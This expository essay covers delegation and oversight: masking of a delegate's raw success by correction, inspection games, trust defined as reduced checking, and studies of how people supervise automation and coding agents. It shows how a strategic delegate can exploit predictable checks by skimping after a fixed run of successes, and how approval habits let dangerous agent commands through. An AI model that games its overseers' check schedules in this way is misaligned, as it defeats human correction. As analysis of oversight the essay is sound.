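Suppose the secretary's p is 0.7 and checks catch 80 per cent of her failures in time to repair them. The speaker then arrives with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.94. That is well above the 0.86 boundary, so an organiser who judges her by arrivals will drop the checks, and the arrival rate will fall to 0.7. With checks, the chance of six arrivals in a row is 69 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for six bookings that needed no repair. Any secretary with a p above 0.32 would produce enough arrivals under supervision to look fit to work without it, though at 0.32 leaving her alone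 is worth −7.

The arrival rate shows how much broad trust the organiser can have while the control is in place. To decide whether to remove it, the organiser needs to know how often she would succeed without it.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking and models it mathematically for delegation between AI systems. A delegate succeeds at a raw rate u, and a corrector repairs a fraction c of its faulty results. The corrected success rate is u + (1 − u) × c, the same calculation as for the speaker's arrival. The masking index is the corrected rate divided by the raw rate. In Azevedo's worked example, a raw rate of 0.667 and a c of 0.70 give a corrected rate of 0.90 and an index of 1.35, so the system appears 35 per cent more competent than the delegate's record justifies.

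That 35 per cent comes partly from how the model treats old evidence. Records lose relevance over time, and the example assumes that the estimate then drifts towards zero. This drift alone lowers the raw rate from the delegate's true skill of 0.80 to 0.667. Using 0.80 in the formula gives a corrected rate of 0.94 and an index of about 1.18, so masking remains but the gap is about half as large.

Azevedo also considers chains in which each delegate works on the corrected output of the previous one. In simulations of a five-step chain, the index rose from 1.77 at the first step to 2.20 at the last. Later delegates start from imperfect material, so more of the final quality comes from the corrector. If a secretary passes the booking to a travel agent and fixes the agent's mistakes, an organiser who sees only good tickets learns little about the agent and may wrongly conclude that the secretary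 is unnecessary.

In another simulation, a policy that based authority on corrected results granted 36 per cent too much. Azevedo proposes recording results before and after correction at every handover, and using only the uncorrected results to decide how much freedom to give. This is easy for a program that can save each draft. With the secretary, the organiser would have to note what she was about to book before mentioning that the date was wrong, and people rarely do this when they correct each other in conversation.

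The model can also be used to estimate how long a delegator can wait before checking again. Azevedo divides the margin between achievable and required quality by the rate at which quality declines, after allowing for the workflow's complexity. If the secretary's p is 0.95, the boundary is 0.86 and her performance slips by 0.01 a month (perhaps because airline websites change), the organiser can wait nearly nine months. The formula overestimated the time by about 20 per cent in Azevedo's own simulations, so seven months would be safer.

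Azevedo's rule for allocating work is less convincing. It gives the most work to agents with a success rate of about 0.75 and less to agents at either extreme, so an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would get less than one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. This follows from how the model defines the burden of oversight, which becomes very large when an agent is nearly always right. The rule would make sense if the delegator had to review every agent, but a delegator can leave a reliable one alone.

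The masking formula is close to arithmetic, so it doesn't need much empirical support. The rest of the model does need it, and has little so far. Azevedo tests it mainly on a simulator built from the same assumptions, plus a partly real reconstruction of a software project with 2,400 items. In the reconstruction, the reviewing stage had a success rate of 0.62 before correction and 0.90 after. The corrector always catches the same proportion of errors, and the delegates never adapt to being corrected. Azevedo acknowledges that these limits define the scope of the claim.

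### Delegates who anticipate the checks

A delegate who does adapt creates a different problem. Suppose that the secretary can save herself trouble worth 10 by skimping on a booking. If the organiser checks and finds out, she loses 40 instead. Without a check, the organiser cannot tell skimping from bad luck, because she can blame the airline. If the organiser checks with probability q, skimping is worth

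10 × (1 − q) − 40 × q = 10 − 50q

to her, which is zero when q is 0.2. An organiser who checks slightly more than one booking in five therefore removes the temptation.

The organiser's willingness to check that often depends on the cost. For simplicity, suppose that the delegate fails only when she skimps and that a check always finds the problem. As before, a check costs 12, and a repair improves the outcome by 110. Checking is then worthwhile only if the delegate skimps more than 12/110 of the time, or about 11 per cent.

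Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the organiser always checked, she would never skimp, so the checks would be wasted. If the organiser then stopped checking, she would start skimping. In the equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing, the organiser checks 20 per cent of the time and she skimps 11 per cent of the time, both unpredictably.

If the loss rises from 40 to 90, she skimps exactly as often in equilibrium, but the organiser checks 10 per cent of the time instead of 20. Each side's rate has to leave the other side with nothing to gain from changing. Her loss affects only her own calculation, so it determines how often the organiser needs to check. How often she skimps depends on the cost of a check and the value of a repair to the organiser, and neither has changed. Lowering the cost of a check to 6 would reduce her rate of skimping to about 5.5 per cent. The heavier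 penalty doesn't benefit the organiser, who saves on checks but misses more of the failures, so a booking is still worth about 78.6 on average.

George Tsebelis applied this argument to the law in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990). Experiments have supported only half of it. In a 2009 laboratory study, Heiko Rauhut found that heavier punishments led inspectors to check less, as the theory predicts, but also led people to break the rules less often. Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman and colleagues (2014) likewise found that fines deterred people in an inspection game. People seem to respond directly to a heavy penalty, without first working out that inspectors will check less because of it.

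The result also depends on the organiser deciding each time whether to check. If the organiser instead commits in advance to checking 21 per cent of bookings, and the secretary believes it, she never skimps and a booking is worth about 92.5. A heavier penalty then does help, because the organiser can announce a lower rate. But the organiser will be tempted to skip each check, knowing that it will find nothing. One solution is to let someone else choose which bookings to check, for example a colleague who draws one name in five from a hat.

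A strategic secretary could exploit the organiser's rule in the learning example. If she knows that checks stop after six successes, she can do six bookings carefully and skimp on the seventh. The organiser then resumes checking, she does about six more good bookings, and the cycle repeats. A booking is then worth about 63 on average, compared with 83 with constant checks and 92.5 with random checks at a rate she believes. An organiser who suspects that the delegate may behave strategically should therefore reduce checks as confidence grows, but never stop them completely or make them predictable.

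This conflicts slightly with the findings on resentment. A fixed probation period for everyone is unlikely to insult anybody, but a calculating delegate would know when to start skimping. Random checks at the same rate for everyone might avoid both problems.

### Trust as checking less often

Some researchers define trust itself as this kind of reduction in checking. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, The Anh Han, Cedric Perret and Simon Powers (2021) studied repeated games in which players choose whether to cooperate, and finding out what the other player did lowers a player's payoff. They compared players who always check, such as those using Tit-for-Tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), with players who use a trust-based strategy. Trust-based players cooperate as long as they see the other player cooperating, and after a set number of rounds of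 mutual cooperation, they check only occasionally.

Han, Perret and Powers used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common in a population. They found that the trust-based strategies could outcompete Tit-for-Tat when checking was costly enough. In the speaker example, checking all 50 successful bookings costs 600, while checking the first six and then one in five costs about 178.

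Occasional checks can be enough because the delegate values the relationship. Suppose each booking is worth 8 to the secretary, there is a 90 per cent chance of another after each one, and the organiser drops her for good if a check finds her skimping. Her future work is then worth 72, so if skimping saves her 10, the organiser can deter it by checking about 14 per cent of the time. If the chance of another booking is only 50 per cent, her future work is worth 8, and even checking every booking would not deter her. A delegator may therefore need to increase control towards the end of a long and happy relationship, when confidence is highest, or give the delegate another reason to do the work well.

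Defining trust as reduced checking makes it observable, since researchers can count checks but cannot see beliefs. But a delegator may check less only because checks have become more expensive, so the definition fits badly with Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, in which trust depends on beliefs. Han, Perret and Powers partly avoid this problem because their players reduce their checks only after seeing cooperation.

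A later paper by Perret, Han and colleagues, *The Evolution of Trust as a Cognitive Shortcut in Repeated Interactions* (2025), extended the analysis to a wide range of two-player games. Trust-based strategies again did better than Tit-for-Tat in many of these games if checking reduced a player's payoff, and their presence raised the overall level of cooperation. This held even when some players built up trust to exploit it. The effect was especially strong when players sometimes failed to cooperate by accident. One likely reason is that players who seldom check miss most of these slips, so they are less likely to start the long series of reprisals that can follow when a player checks every round and retaliates.

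That tolerance helps only if the slips are harmless or nobody could have repaired them. The organiser who doesn't notice a forgotten booking loses a speaker. In these games, a check only helps a player decide how to treat the other player next time, so the games leave out safety control, which is often the main reason to check.

Han, Perret and Powers also predict that people will use trust-based strategies more with intelligent machines than with each other, because a machine's actions are less transparent and so take more effort to check. The prediction seems plausible, but people wouldn't necessarily be right to do this. A task that is hard to check later is usually hard to check at the beginning too, when the user needs to find out whether the machine is reliable enough to leave unchecked. If the user cannot tell a good result from a bad one, six apparent successes are very weak evidence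 about p. The effort of checking then leads the user to check less when there is least evidence that this is safe.

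## How do people supervise machines in practice?

People who leave a machine unchecked may have good evidence that it works, or they may be busy, tired or in the habit of clicking "yes". To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how well the machine performed and what its users believed about it, as well as how often they checked it. Psychologists began to collect this information around 1990 by having volunteers run simulated factories.

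### Trust and self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Participants could leave each part of the plant to its controller or run it by hand. While the experimenters introduced faults, participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In results published in 1992, trust dropped when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually, so it depended on earlier trust as well as the plant's current performance.

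Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked these ratings and choices across four experiments, and Lee and Moray published a model of the choice in 1994. Participants generally used a controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise took over. Trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in their use of the three controllers. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, say, a little more cautiously, that people whose self-confidence exceeds their trust will "often" do without the automation.

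Comparing trust with self-confidence ignores costs, which Castelfranchi and Falcone's decision rule includes. In the speaker example, the organiser does better to leave the booking to a secretary who succeeds only 75 per cent of the time, but an organiser who compared only trust and self-confidence would make it personally. The plant study reveals little about how people weigh such costs, because participants were at the controls either way. The model predicts choices from ratings, so it also doesn't show whether the ratings were accurate.

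In two experiments with a similar simulation, Muir and Moray (1996, *Trust in automation. Part II*) found that the more participants trusted a component, the less they monitored it. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that did not affect the plant's output. This loss of trust may be reasonable, because a harmless fault can warn of a harmful one. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components, so participants seem to have been fairly selective in their distrust.

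These results match the direction of the rule that control should fall as confidence rises, but they don't show whether participants monitored the right amount. The basis of the trust is also in some doubt. Muir and Moray had found that it rested first on faith in the machine and only later on its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

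### Watching a machine that seldom fails

People monitor a machine less when they trust it, but also when they have other tasks to do. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system checked the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

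However, a person can miss a fault without being careless. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone who checks a reliable machine as often as they should will still miss some failures. For example, the organiser should not check a secretary who fails only one time in twenty, so the organiser will miss every failure. We can call monitoring poor only if we know how much harm a miss does and what else the person could have done with the time.

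The 1993 experiment partly answers this objection. The system was about equally reliable on average in both conditions, so the volunteers who relaxed had no better average record to justify it. Volunteers may have been right to watch a changing system more closely, but those who saw a steady record seem to have relaxed more than it warranted.

### Editing an agent's plan and approving its steps

People who use language-model agents often supervise them by approving a plan, or by approving each step as the agent proposes it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both methods with 248 people and an agent that did everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its steps, some could do both, and some neither. Every participant worked on the same six tasks, and the researchers chose three for which the agent's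 initial plan was flawed.

| Task | Agent's initial plan | Correct result, agent alone | Correct result, person could edit plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 22% |
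| Average | | 54% | 56% |

With about 60 people in each group, most of the differences on single tasks could be due to chance. The effects of involvement were clear only for the currency, alarm and trip tasks. The overall pattern is still suggestive, because people helped on tasks where the agent nearly always failed and did harm where it nearly always succeeded.

The earlier calculations of safety control assumed that the organiser never spoils a good booking. These participants did spoil good work. On the alarm and flight tasks, they turned roughly 11 per cent of the results that would have been correct into wrong ones. On the currency and trip tasks, they rescued roughly 15 per cent of the failures. If s is the agent's own chance of success, involvement changes the overall chance by

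(1 − s) × 0.15 − s × 0.11

which is positive only when s is below about 0.58. With supervisors like these, a delegator should stop intervening well before the agent becomes reliable, even if intervention costs nothing. The AI supervisors that Canale and Soulis tested interrupted some good runs too, but almost never ruined them.

Being involved did not help people judge the agent either. After each task, they said whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome, and they were right about 65 per cent of the time whether or not they had been able to step in. For the trip, where the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the instructions, they were right between 28 and 42 per cent of the time. Gaole He and colleagues also report that few people distrusted the flawed plans, but this overstates how often people were wrong, because anyone who trusted the credit card plan was counted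 as wrong, although an agent left alone with that plan got the right result 78 per cent of the time.

People who could step in reported more effort and less confidence. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model long since replaced, so the success rates do not describe current agents. But errors in a neatly numbered plan may still be hard to spot. One participant wrote that the default plans "looked fine" and that only a couple clearly needed another look.

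### What experienced users do

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, can see how people supervise it over months of real work, which no laboratory study can match. But Anthropic sells the agent, and it used its own models for much of the classification behind the figures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a request and its next stop.

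Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users supervise differently, not just less, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the rise in interruptions as slight, and experienced users still let the agent run uninterrupted in more than nine turns out of ten. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to continue alone.

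The two trends may also come from different people. The approval data cover users who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Even if the same people account for both trends, an interruption prevents an irreversible action only if the user is looking at the screen and reacts in time.

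The evidence is mixed on whether users relax control because agents have proved reliable. Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which is consistent with this explanation. But the longest turns grew smoothly, from under 25 to over 45 minutes in a few months, without jumps when better models came out. Users whose trust closely followed performance would probably have responded to each release, though people need time to learn what a new model can do.

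People also seem to be less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, a human had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. If agents fail more often at complex tasks, the rule implies more control there, unless control also takes more effort. It probably does, because a long task has too many steps to approve one by one. Both percentages are upper limits, since the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

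Users also control some kinds of decision much more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In the theory's terms, this is open delegation in which people keep control of the goal.

In the same analysis, each request by a user whom the classifier rated an expert at the task set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Lee and Moray's model would suggest the opposite, since experts should have more confidence in themselves and so delegate less. Experts may write requests that an agent can follow for longer, and they can check the result more easily. If so, skill makes delegation safer as well as less necessary. The plant's operators did not have to tell the controllers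 what to do, so their skill could not help in this way.

### Confidence or habit?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention users paid, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of the proposed actions were harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented, so they were capable of saying no.

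Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier, the basis of the product's "auto mode", blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

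Fatigue may well explain part of the decline, but most of the problem was there before anybody could have been tired, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. The decline could also come from testers learning, correctly, that requests in this study were nearly always harmless. They were also working in a test environment, where a bad command could not hurt anything of theirs. Anthropic published the result to justify a new default for its product, and an independent repetition with people working on their own projects would be useful. Whatever the reason for the misses, approval from someone who behaves like these testers gives very little protection.

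How much attention is justified depends on the stakes. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a command properly and reading always reveals the danger. If a dangerous command loses an hour's work, reading is worthwhile when more than one command in 360 is dangerous. If it loses a 40-hour week, the threshold is one in 14,400. A developer who skims a hundred requests a day saves about 17 minutes, which may be reasonable in a scratch folder but a serious mistake on a server that customers use.

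Many requests don't give the user enough information to tell these cases apart. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of the reports, failures of user review contributed to the damage. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do to the files. One such request was to run a short installation script, which sounds routine but can contain any command. The reports cover only accidents, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

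Surveys give more direct evidence of habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when a deadline was close. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because an agent can delete a folder or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

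Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than others did. If approval followed confidence in the agent, one would expect the opposite. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and face more requests, so knowing about incidents may not have made developers less careful, but it does not seem to have made them more careful either. Wu and colleagues also found that the autonomy developers reported giving their agents varied more between developers than between activities. Under the decision rule, the activity should matter a good deal, because a mistake in a draft document does less harm than a mistake in a live system. Some of the variation between developers could still be sensible, since their projects and skills differ.

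Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers were requests for agents with limited powers, visible work or reversible actions. These requests are sensible for developers who know they won't read everything, because limiting the possible damage makes it less valuable to read each action an agent proposes, and an undo button lets the user check afterwards.

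### More work than people can check

Even attentive reviewers run out of time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting them. The company buys coding agents and took no part in the analysis.

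Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI programs rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

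The amount of reviewing rose even though the shares fell. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number that got a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, from 39 to about 65, while the number that got no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

When the company checked less, the proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but Hao He and colleagues point out that such measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The timing also suggests that reviewers checked less because they had more to review. Their load doubled, but the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, and silent approvals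 made up most of the difference. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review as others, so reviewers do not seem to have singled out the agents' work for less attention.

In a dataset of agents' pull requests to public projects, reviewers also became more lenient with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while the number of comments on lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

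Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That seems wrong, because reviewers with good reason to be more confident should inspect less, and better code also gives them less to comment on. The figures therefore fit either explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

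*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but the gap vanished after an adjustment for who had contributed them. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a few very productive people. Among heavy contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent.

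In public projects where people worked with AI, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors with little or no ownership of the code, meaning little share in its earlier development, had their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Reviewers might reasonably do the opposite, checking newcomers most and easing off once someone has a long, good record. The study did not compare the kinds of task each group took on, so contributors with little ownership may have been sending in smaller or safer changes.
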